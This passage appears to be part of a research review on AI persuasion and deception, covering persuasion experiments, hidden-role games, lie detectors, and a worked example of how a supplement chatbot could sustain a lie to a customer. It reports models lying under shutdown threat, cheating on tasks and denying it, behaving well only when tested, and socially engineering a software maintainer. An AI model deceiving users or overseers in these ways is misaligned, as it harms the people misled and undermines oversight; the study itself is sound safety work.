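*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people's quiz answers, and suggested that its more confident language might be the reason. The contest with the debaters also provides evidence against this explanation. The AI in that contest used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

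Still, the experiment suggests that throughput explains only how the AI surpassed experts. Even at human speed, it matched champion debaters who had spent weeks preparing, and its effect was about twice that of ordinary online workers in the first study, so something else must explain how it reached expert level.

The comparison was not entirely even either. Conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 turns, against 4.7 with the coached debaters. Multiplying turns by words per message gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the AI at full speed. So the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive word for word. But the slowed AI still had instructions to supply lots of information, and it might have done better with instructions suited to short messages. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited,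 so a real campaign might close some of the gap by preparing answers in advance.

The restriction also changed several things at once. A 55-word reply leaves less room to state facts, explain them, or acknowledge what the listener said. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a fast AI with short messages or a slow AI with long ones, so nobody knows how much of the lead depended on speed and how much on length.

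### Volume as a substitute for understanding

Making more claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little, or because listeners treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Different people may also respond to different arguments, so a persuader who makes 37 claims would be more likely to make one that works on a given listener. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart.

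If the last explanation is correct, an AI can persuade people without theory of mind by making many claims. A human persuader with time for only a dozen has to work out which ones the listener will care about, but an AI can send every claim it has and let the listener find the relevant ones. This tactic failed in MindGames, where the target was a bot that would pick the wrong proposal if it learned too much. But a human reader can skip claims that don't sway them, and weak claims seem to do the persuader little harm.

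The AI may also have modelled its listeners. Moore and colleagues point out that open-ended conversations cannot show whether a persuader is tracking someone's beliefs or simply supplying facts the person has not heard. If the AI did model its listeners, the slowed-down condition shows that this was not enough to beat the coached debaters without the extra volume.

The conspiracy experiments look at first like evidence against volume. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by at least as much as before. They suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. But the cut was small compared with the one in the debating study, where going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2pp. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues assume in their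 analysis, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should cost about

4.2 × log(26.2 / 17.7) / log(37 / 12) ≈ 1.5 points

The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points or more. The calculation is rough because the topics and counting methods differ, but it shows that the two results are compatible.

Costello and colleagues also found that a single message replying to the participant's stated belief and reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So the effect does not require repeated back-and-forth, but it might require responding to what the person has said, because the researchers did not test a message that gave everyone the same facts.

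Newer models may make more claims even with the same prompt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt and 60 issues from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

### Studies in which personalisation mattered more

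*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 Americans debated social and political questions for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received a short profile of the participant, with details such as age, education and politics. The odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher against GPT-4 with a profile than against a person without one. Against GPT-4 without a profile, they were 22% higher, which could be due to chance. People given a profile were no more persuasive than people without one.

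The article originally reported that GPT-4 was reliably more persuasive with the profile than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in September 2026 after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The best estimate is still that the profile raised the odds by 49%, but plausible values range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The study is therefore consistent with personalisation helping a lot or not at all.

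This experiment also differed from the later ones in how much the AI wrote, which may be important. The instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. Under that limit, GPT-4 without a profile of its opponent was about as persuasive as a person, as the later work on slowed-down AI would lead one to expect. Knowing the listener may help most when a persuader can say only a little.

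A study of short fundraising appeals gives this idea some support. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals of at most 280 characters by GPT-4.5 and by human writers. Readers could split a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Tailoring an appeal to the reader's age, gender, politics and religion made it more successful in one of two experiments. In the other, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of reader did worse. GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than the human writers in both experiments, with no advantage in length, so throughput cannot be its only strength. But the human writers were students and members of the public, who might also have raised less than a professional fundraiser.

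Older research is more favourable to tailoring. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies of printed health material, in which tailored versions were better at changing behaviour. But a leaflet cannot respond to its reader, so tailoring has more to add there than in a conversation. Tailoring political messages has often shown no such benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither targeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

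One objection to studies that find little benefit from personalisation is that they used the wrong information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to someone's age or party should not be expected to work if these mean little to them, and that personality and moral values should work better. This objection is fair for studies that used a few demographic facts, but less convincing for the 2025 experiments, where the model also had participants' own reasons for their opinions and personalisation still added less than 1pp. None of these studies tested a system that had interacted with someone for months, when personalisation would be most likely to work.

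### Opinions and actions

The case for throughput concerns opinions and is much weaker for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

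Telling the model to supply information about the issue was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model choose and combine tactics during the conversation, raised signing by 23.7 points. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures in either experiment, but the experiments had only 15 and eight conditions, too few to rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

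This may be partly because the two tasks involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised and needed prompting to sign. Facts are useful for persuading the first group but may be irrelevant to the second.

This makes the donation result harder to interpret. The AI beat the canvassers by a wide margin, but the researchers did not test a slowed-down AI, so they cannot say whether it won because it could say more in the same time. The success of the combined strategy might suggest that reading the listener helps more with actions than with opinions, but that strategy beat the next-best one by only 2.5 points, and all eight strategies worked.

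### Why most of this is persuasion

Most of the persuasion measured in these experiments appears to work by appealing to people's reasoning, so it does not count as manipulation. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 to change people's minds without evidence or reasoned argument. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the evidence-based conversations. Participants who changed their minds after the evidence-based conversations mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them.

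Another sign of manipulation is that it often stops working once the target knows about it. When Costello and colleagues warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, its persuasive effect did not shrink detectably. *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, however, found that such a disclosure reduced persuasion.

Shopping is a harder case because the seller's interests and the buyer's can conflict. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 27% when the chatbot only listed it first. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered the figure only to 55%, while telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered it to 41%. Secrecy evidently did not drive the sales, and buyers valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without the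 promotion.

Two features of the experiments with experts are more troubling. One is how fast the AI makes claims. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that long, instant replies may leave listeners less chance to think of objections. If people are swayed by the number of claims, the AI is bypassing their judgement rather than informing it. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. But this is weak reassurance, because so little of either effect lasted.

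Listeners also could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A listener who reasons carefully from false claims can still be deceived. Whether the deception is strategic depends on why the model made the claims, which the experiments were not designed to test.

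Liu and colleagues studied deliberate misleading by telling persuaders, either Claude or paid humans, to argue for the wrong answer on half the questions in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. They gave the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that their partner was unreliable.

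## Planning a deception and keeping it up

Claude was apparently found out in the quiz, but a deceiver who wants more than one wrong answer from someone has to avoid detection for as long as the false belief is useful. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception as sustained roughly when a series of messages gradually shapes the listener's beliefs and those beliefs keep departing from the truth in a way that benefits the deceiver.

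A lie that nobody questions needs no upkeep. But suppose the woman who sleeps badly talks to the supplement chatbot every week for two months, and the chatbot's objective is to keep her as a customer. It then has five things to do:

| Step | What the chatbot does | Ability it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| See that a false belief would help | Works out that she will stop buying if she learns that the trials disagree | Planning toward a goal |
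| Choose a form | Describes the one favourable trial and leaves out the rest | Predicting what she will infer |
| Predict doubts | Expects her doctor to object, and tells her that doctors know little about supplements | Theory of mind |
| Stay consistent | Takes account in week six of a promise it made in week two | Memory |
| Repair the story | Explains why she still sleeps badly after a month | Theory of mind and improvisation |

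Language models are much better at some of these steps than at others.

### Seeing that a lie would help

Early experiments tested little beyond this step. In 2023, Hagendorff gave language models short stories with two possible actions. In one story, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and the model has to protect the object by choosing which room to point to. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room about 99% of the time. In a harder version, the burglar expects a lie, so only the truth will mislead him. GPT-4 pointed to the correct room about 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step first.

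Shi and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that an ability to deceive had emerged in leading models. The experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Each story gave the model two options, one of which was a lie, and ended as soon as the model chose, so the model never had to defend its answer.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) also isolates the moment when the model chooses whether to lie, but in a more detailed scenario. The researchers wrote a transcript of a game in which the model is secretly the leader of the fascists, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The game has a law against lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it.

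Whether a model lies when it has the opportunity depends heavily on what is at stake. *Lying to Win* (2026) used a guessing game in which the model secretly picks an object. The researchers copied the conversation at the final guess and asked about a different object in each copy, so a model that answered "no" in every copy had to be lying in one of them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B reacted very differently to a threat of shutdown. One never lied under neutral instructions or when the researchers only defined what counted as losing, but under the threat it lied in 17% of games about vehicles and 83% of games about cutlery.

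Shkolnikov recommends this kind of comparison, and it makes forgetfulness an unlikely explanation, since the contradictions appeared only with the threat. But lying is no more useful in a game about cutlery than in one about vehicles, so the difference between their rates is a reason not to treat any single rate as the model's propensity to deceive, especially as the cutlery figure comes from only six versions of the game. *DecepEval* (2026), which pairs neutral and tempting versions of tasks in 28 professional scenarios, likewise reports that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict affect how models deceive.

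### Keeping quiet is harder than lying

A false statement is easy to produce, but the listener can check it. An omission involves no false statement, but the model has to keep the missing fact out of everything else it writes. A misleading truth passes fact-checking, but it works only if the model correctly predicts what the listener will infer from it. Shi and colleagues suspect that strategically deceptive systems may tend to use misleading truths because they are the hardest to detect and penalise. They suggest pairing each test of factual accuracy with tests of whether the model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

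Models have been bad at withholding information. In the board game Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The other players give clues to show each other that they know the word, while trying not to reveal it to the chameleon. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) reports that AI chameleons guessed the word about 87% of the time, and that the models protecting it often revealed too much.

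In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games and found the same weakness. Half of the models gave away their side's secret in Chameleon and in Spyfall, where the secret is a location. In Chameleon, the stronger models kept the secret word out of their clues, where the restriction is most obvious, but often named it in the discussion afterwards.

Across the ten models, success at keeping these secrets correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with a test of theory of mind in conversations, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with tests of general knowledge and reasoning. These figures are rough because there were only ten models, but they are plausible, since a player keeping a secret has to track what each listener already knows and what a remark would add. The best of the ten models were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, and none was near the frontier in 2026. The results therefore identify a difficult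 step but do not show that current leading models still fail at it.

### Consistency and repair

Small improvements in reliability can greatly lengthen a deception. Suppose that each message has a probability s of containing a slip that the listener notices, and that the deceiver can explain away a share r of those slips. If the slips are independent, the probability that the deception survives n messages is

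[1 − s(1 − r)]ⁿ

If a deceiver slips in 1% of messages and cannot repair any of the slips, the deception has a 37% chance of surviving 100 messages and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The chance of surviving 500 rises to 61% if the deceiver can explain away nine slips in ten, or makes a tenth as many. The calculation assumes that slips are independent, which real ones are not, because one contradiction makes a listener look for others. It still shows why a test of ten messages is weak evidence about a deception that lasts for months.

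One advantage language models have over human liars is that they can reread the whole conversation before each reply, as long as it fits within the amount of text they can process at once. To recall earlier conversations, they need some form of stored memory. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites a study of long poker sessions in which models learned to anticipate their opponents only when they had memory that lasted between hands.

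The length of an interaction can reverse the ranking of models, so evaluators who run only short tests may worry about the wrong one. *So Long Sucker*, an experiment from January 2026, used a four-player game designed by John Nash and three other game theorists, in which a player has to betray allies to win. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of games that lasted about 17 turns, but only 10% of those that lasted about 54. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 9% to 90%. The longer games also had more pieces and more complicated positions, so length may not be the only reason for the reversal.

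A consistent story can also fail because events contradict it. In the game Avalon, hidden evil players sabotage quests, and everyone learns whether each quest succeeded, so a liar cannot stop evidence from accumulating. *AVCORP* (2026) tested how well models could identify the evil players as the games went on. Every model did worse in the first round, before any quest had ended, than in the third. One small model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right players. Part of this rise may come from a growing willingness to accuse anyone, since the model named 0.7 suspects per round on average although there were always two evil players.

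The best evidence about deception over days comes from a simulated romance scam in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). For a week, 22 people texted with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. They came to trust the AI more than the human. The AI also got 46% of them to comply with a request, a substantially higher rate than the human achieved. In one conversation, the AI was nearly exposed but recovered and went on to build a deep emotional connection. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it.

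The participants evidently had enough information to identify the AI but did not use it until someone gave them a reason to. The study is small, and 46% is only about ten people. The result is worrying mainly because the AI only had to keep people believing that it was a person, and most of an affectionate conversation is compatible with that belief. A scam like this needs much less consistency than an invented trading record that an accountant will inspect.

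### Hidden-role games

Researchers often study deception through games with secret roles, because they can check who lied about their role and who won. *WOLF* (2025) uses an eight-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves and six villagers, including a seer and a doctor. Each night, the werewolves choose a villager to eliminate, the seer can inspect one player's role, and the doctor can protect one player. During the day, the players debate and can exile a suspect by majority vote. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number.

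Models playing Werewolf use tactics that nobody programmed. The Decoder describes a tournament between models in which one werewolf sacrificed its partner to appear more trustworthy. The Chinese model Kimi-K2 falsely claimed to be the witch, a villager with special powers, and got the real witch eliminated. Stronger models generally argued better and acted more strategically, though the improvement was uneven.

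Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared 18 models as deceivers and as detectors in a similar game, *Among Us*, in which impostors try to kill the crew of a spaceship without being caught. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes rather than imitation of text, were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Developers use this kind of training for most reasoning models, so the result suggests the gap could widen as models advance.

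*SocialGym* gives reason for doubt. It rates each model separately on both sides of every hidden-role game, using the Elo scale from chess. Against the same opponents, a lead of D points multiplies a player's odds of winning by 10^(D/400), so 400 points means ten times the odds. In Resistance, a relative of Avalon, spies try to get onto mission teams and the other players try to keep them off. The ratings of a fairly capable model and a very small one were:

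| Side in Resistance | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-5-mini's odds, relative to Qwen2.5-3B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 1076 | 1050 | 1.2 times |
| Resistance | 1296 | 603 | 54 times |

As spies, the two models were nearly equal. The more capable model's advantage came almost entirely from games where it had to find the spies, which is the opposite of the pattern in Among Us. He and colleagues report that even within the same game, some models are better at deceiving than detecting, while others are the reverse. The rules probably explain some of the contrast with Among Us, because a spy in Resistance can do a lot of damage just by being on a team, so skill at lying may make little difference to who wins.

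The link between deception and general ability also depends on the game. Models' ratings in the six hidden-role games correlated at 0.76 to 0.81 with their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But in games of pure bluffing, such as Liar's Dice, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came third of the ten models and the 27-billion-parameter version came last.

### Does deceiving improve faster than detecting?

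These ratings can't settle the question, because points for deceiving and points for detecting have no common unit. A better test would have the same model play both sides and measure whether the deceivers win more often as models become more capable. *SocialGym* excluded such games by design. WOLF reports that werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns and that other players judged honesty with about 52% accuracy, which makes lying look easier than detecting lies. However, as *Confident at the moment of action* points out, WOLF identifies lies by asking the speaker, so its results depend on speakers reporting their own lies truthfully.

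For severe harm, the most important detectors of deception are people and the systems that monitor AI models. People are often poor at detecting it, and nothing suggests they are getting better. Participants in the romance-scam study recognised the AI only in hindsight, and listeners in the contest with the debaters were hardly more suspicious of persuaders who made more inaccurate claims.

Automatic lie detectors work better on larger models, at least for simple lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. One detector read the model's written reasoning, and the other three used internal activity or the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. All four worked better on more capable models when the lies came from instructions in the prompt. The three that did not read the reasoning performed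 much worse on models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs.

The detector that read the reasoning still achieved 82% accuracy on those models, averaged over lies and honest answers. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by checking that they appeared in the reasoning. A deceptive model that kept its plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger models were generally better at spotting lies, though not at every step up in size. Models trained to detect lies barely outperformed models that were only prompted to do so on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

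Deception by models plausibly outpaces detection by unaided people, because models improve and human judgement does not. The claim is too broad when it also covers detection by other models, because that outcome depends on the game and on where the lie came from. Nobody has measured the trends in deception and detection on the same scale.

### How superhuman is AI at extracting secrets?

The boldest claim about AI deceiving people comes from Gausen's talk on AISI's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, which described AI systems as "superhuman in the ability to extract secret information from users". In the research, about 16,000 people played social deduction games with AI systems and had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI.

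The study is impressively large, and its participants were real people with a reason to be careful, which most work on hidden-role games lacks. But calling the AI "superhuman" requires comparing it with humans, and the talk gives no figures for how often the AI or human questioners got the secret. AISI does not seem to have published a paper with those figures.

The incentive also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Participants had a reason to keep quiet only if they were talking to an AI. A human questioner could remove that reason by truthfully convincing them that they were talking to a human, while an AI could do so only by deceiving them. If the AI still did better than human questioners, it might have been more convincing as a human, better at getting people to talk despite their suspicions, or better at inferring the secret from careless remarks, as the chameleons did. Such inference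 requires no deception. Gausen's summary does not distinguish between these abilities.

It also matters which humans the AI beat. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes four levels of influence, which are those of a median person, a median professional, the best humans, and a superhuman persuader. AISI's persuasion study used champion debaters to reach the upper end of this scale. To support the same claim about extracting secrets, AISI would need to compare the AI with people who extract information for a living, such as detectives or experienced fraudsters, under the same rules and with the same amount of time.

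*Who are you?* (2026) shows one way to set up a fairer comparison. An AI imitates a particular person in a text chat with that person's friends, while the real person answers alongside it. An AI could do better than a human impersonator and still lose to the real person most of the time. Even if friends could not tell the AI from the real person, that would not prove that no human impersonator could do as well. Until AISI reports comparable figures, "effective at extracting secrets from ordinary people" is a safer description of its result than "superhuman".

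### What situational awareness adds

A careful deceiver has to know what the listener can check. The supplement chatbot would benefit from knowing whether its company stores the conversations, whether the chatbot will have access to them next week, and whether the customer might ask another copy of the model the same question and get a different answer. A model can understand its listener perfectly and still lack these facts about its own circumstances.

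An AISI test from July 2026 illustrates the difference. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI knew about the cheating anyway, so the denials hid nothing. They may have been attempts at concealment, or just a habit of presenting work in a good light. A model that better understood its situation would have recognised that its overseers could inspect what it had done, and might have confessed, or cheated only where it left no trace.

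Situational awareness can therefore let a model deceive selectively. Shi and colleagues give the example of strategic sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people because it predicts that agreement will lead to good ratings, not merely because training made it agreeable. The same awareness would let a model behave well whenever it recognised a test, which is a serious problem for evaluators.

A fraudster's chatbot needs much less situational awareness than a model that deceives its own developers. The fraudster can write the relevant facts into the chatbot's instructions, including what the victim can verify, while the model deceiving its developers must work these out alone. Situational awareness is therefore probably part of the minimal set of capabilities for deceiving developers, but not for fraud.

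### What games with fixed rules leave out

A hidden-role game gives the model most of the information a real deceiver has to discover, including the goal, who has to be fooled, and what everyone can see. The rules also permit lying, so a high win rate is evidence of the ability to deceive but almost no evidence of the propensity to do so. *Confident at the moment of action* notes that in most such games a player's secret is assigned at the start and never changes. In the paper's own game, players can secretly move the piece they are hiding, so they have to manage a deception that they can revise during play.

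Fluent talk can also hide weak strategy. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models with simple rule-based players and records of human games of Secret Hitler, and found a gap between how well the models talked and how deeply they planned. Practice does not reliably close such gaps. He and colleagues had models review games against themselves and write strategy guides for later use, with mixed results. Such prompting may therefore not reveal what a model could do after proper training, so a poor score is weak evidence that a model is safe.

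Most of these games also lack human players. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study of Among Us, used copies of a single small model and recommends that future work test mixed groups of people and AI agents. A model that fools copies of itself may be exploiting a weakness that people do not share.

Targets also differ in whether they expect deception. Villagers in Werewolf know that someone is lying, and their only task is to find out who. A volunteer who maintains open-source software has no such warning. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which a model used social engineering to try to get such a volunteer to accept malicious code, a tactic that its task did not authorise. But unlike the villagers, the volunteer could inspect the code, ask a colleague, or wait a week before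 replying.

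## Combining the abilities over a long task

To deceive someone who can inspect the evidence, ask a colleague, and wait a week, a system has to coordinate several abilities over many steps. It has to stick to its goal, avoid revealing the truth, remember its story, and change its approach when the target objects. Psychologists group the human versions of these skills under executive function, the mental processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal. These processes include working memory, the flexibility to switch plans, and inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response, such as telling the truth).

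### Lying in children

Lying seems to be a product of theory of mind and executive function. Children are useful for testing this because their abilities develop quickly and at different times.

Children's lying correlates only weakly with theory of mind and executive function. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021), a review of 47 papers with 5,099 participants, reports correlations of 0.17 with theory of mind and 0.13 with executive function. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is about 3% and 2%. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23 with theory of mind, or about 5% of the variation.

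In children, executive function and theory of mind are more strongly linked to keeping up a lie than to telling one. A child who peeks at a hidden toy and denies it, for example, must then avoid naming the toy when asked to guess what it is. Executive function correlated more closely with keeping up the lie than with the initial denial. Lee and Imuta likewise found that theory of mind had its strongest link with keeping up lies and its weakest with children's spontaneous lies.

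Children's first lies seem to require very little ability. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (2021), Zhao, Shang and colleagues tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months, starting just before their fourth birthdays. Each child hid a sticker under one of two cups, and an experimenter then asked where it was. The child kept the sticker if the experimenter looked in the wrong place.

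| Measure | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers, out of ten | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Children who understood that others may not know what they know | 33% | 60% | 89% |
| Children who passed a false-belief test | 10% | 30% | 51% |

At the first test, the children gave misleading answers almost half the time, although only one in ten passed the false-belief test. Neither false-belief understanding nor working memory predicted how much a child's lying would increase. Understanding that other people want different things did predict it, but 91% of the children already understood this at the start, so the result depends on about nine who did not.

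A simpler explanation for the early lies is that they were a learned habit, like a dog whining to be let out. The experimenter always looked under the cup the child pointed to, so a child who had once pointed to the wrong cup and won a sticker could do the same again.

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) reports an experiment that gives better evidence that theory of mind matters. Researchers taught mental-state concepts to three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. These children began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Children taught about physical concepts instead were significantly less likely to lie. So at least some of the children had needed only theory of mind to start lying.

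This is compatible with the weak correlations, because an ability can be essential and still predict almost nothing if nearly everyone has enough of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier study found no link, since the children in it were over four and a half years old on average and could probably all lie.

### Brain size and deception in primates

The evidence from animals is thinner. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) compared the volume of each species' neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with how often researchers had reported deception in that species. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more, even after the paper adjusted for how closely researchers had observed them. Group size and the size of the rest of the brain made no significant difference. The comparison covered 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian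 Monkeys*.

In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) repeated the exercise with 24 species and added a cooperation score based on whether a species forms coalitions, shares food and helps raise others' young. More cooperative species deceived more, and the relative size of the neocortex no longer had a significant effect. In the data from free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of neocortex size was still positive (0.83, with a standard error of 0.63), so the study does not rule out an effect. When the researchers included captive animals, the estimate fell to about zero.

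McNally and Jackson attribute the result to opportunity. Where animals help only those who help them, a cheat who can hide the cheating gets help without giving any in return. Their analysis, like the earlier one, relies almost entirely on anecdotes from people who were watching animals for other reasons. The deception may also have taken little intelligence. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal can mislead others without any idea of what they know, if it has learned how they respond to its behavior. So the primate data are a poor basis for arguing that deception needs a large brain that coordinates many abilities, and an even poorer one for arguing that it needs a large language model that does the same.

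### Do three abilities have to converge?

Shi and colleagues argue that strategic deception becomes possible when a system combines situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* lists nine abilities, grouped into perceiving (which includes theory of mind and situational awareness), planning, and performing (persuasion and tool use).

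Part of the convergence claim is true by definition. Any system that meets the three conditions for strategic deception has some goal-directedness and at least a rudimentary theory of mind, so no experiment could produce an example of strategic deception without them. Experiments can only test how much of each a system needs and whether it also needs situational awareness.

Shi and colleagues' examples suggest that a little situational awareness is enough for deception. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Yet Shi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, which found that the leading models of the time did not have worrying levels of situational awareness or stealth. The example and the finding are compatible if GPT-4 only had to recognize that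 the worker could not see it and might refuse to help a bot.

Their definition is broad enough to include this, since it covers knowing who the model is talking to and what might follow. But most chatbots have some situational awareness by that definition, so the claim is of little use for identifying which of them are dangerous. *Lessons from a Chimp* says more cautiously that situational awareness "may be helpful" to a model that deceives people about its capabilities.

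*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) more usefully pairs abilities with particular dangers. Deception combined with strong planning could allow long-term manipulation, while deception combined with situational awareness could allow a model to behave differently during tests. A romance scammer needs planning but not necessarily situational awareness. The convergence claim therefore applies better to a model that deceives its developers than to fraud.

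### Necessary abilities and interchangeable ones

There are two simple ways to model how abilities combine. In a necessity model, every ability has to work, and the chance of success is the product of the chances that each one does:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If any p is zero, the result is also zero. For example, a chatbot selling supplements would be caught if it forgot its promises, no matter how well it understood its customer.

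In a compensation model, abilities add up:

total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

If abilities combine as a weighted sum, deception succeeds when the total of each ability's level (a) multiplied by its weight (w) is high enough. A forgetful chatbot might therefore still deceive someone by being charming or quick with excuses.

The persuasion experiments favour compensation, since the volume of information seems to have made up for a weak grasp of the listener. Some evidence from deception also supports it. In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) built a system that first infers its target's character, then writes a reply meant to steer the target into acting against its own beliefs and motives. The targets were AI agents in a text adventure, with 36 profiles, each combining one of nine moral alignments with one of four motivations.

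The system identified the target's motivation more than 98% of the time, but the target's belief system at most 49% of the time. It mainly used the motivation, and its effects were concentrated in particular profiles. In 88.5% of the successful deceptions, it made true statements with a misleading slant. So knowing what a target wants can partly replace knowing what the target believes, at least with artificial characters that have only four possible motives.

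The training experiment with three-year-olds favours the view that the abilities are necessary, because those children could not lie until they had learned about other minds. The most plausible model is probably a mixture, in which each ability must reach a minimum level, and beyond that level strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The minimum would depend on the task. Pointing to the wrong cup requires almost no ability, while keeping an auditor satisfied for a year requires a good memory, because charm cannot make up for contradictory accounts.

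### Ten steps in a row

The necessity model has a striking consequence for long tasks. Suppose that a deception has ten steps, that all of them have to succeed, and that the steps are independent and equally reliable. The chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
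| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. An evaluator who ran the whole task 20 times with a model that was 70% reliable on each step would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model was far from being able to do the task.

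This result assumes that the steps fail independently. If they fail together, for example because one target in ten is so sceptical that nothing works on them, the chance of completing ten steps that are each 90% reliable could be as high as 90%. The steep rise also depends on all ten steps improving at the same rate. If nine of them already succeeded 99% of the time and the tenth only half the time, the chance of completing the task would be 46%, and it would rise in proportion to the tenth step's reliability.

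Children's abilities tend to develop together. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, by Devine and Hughes, reports a moderate association between the two abilities across 102 studies of 9,994 children. But language models' abilities are much more uneven. A model can write a flawless letter but fail to ask its reader a single question, so one lagging ability may well hold back the rest.

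### Sudden or smooth?

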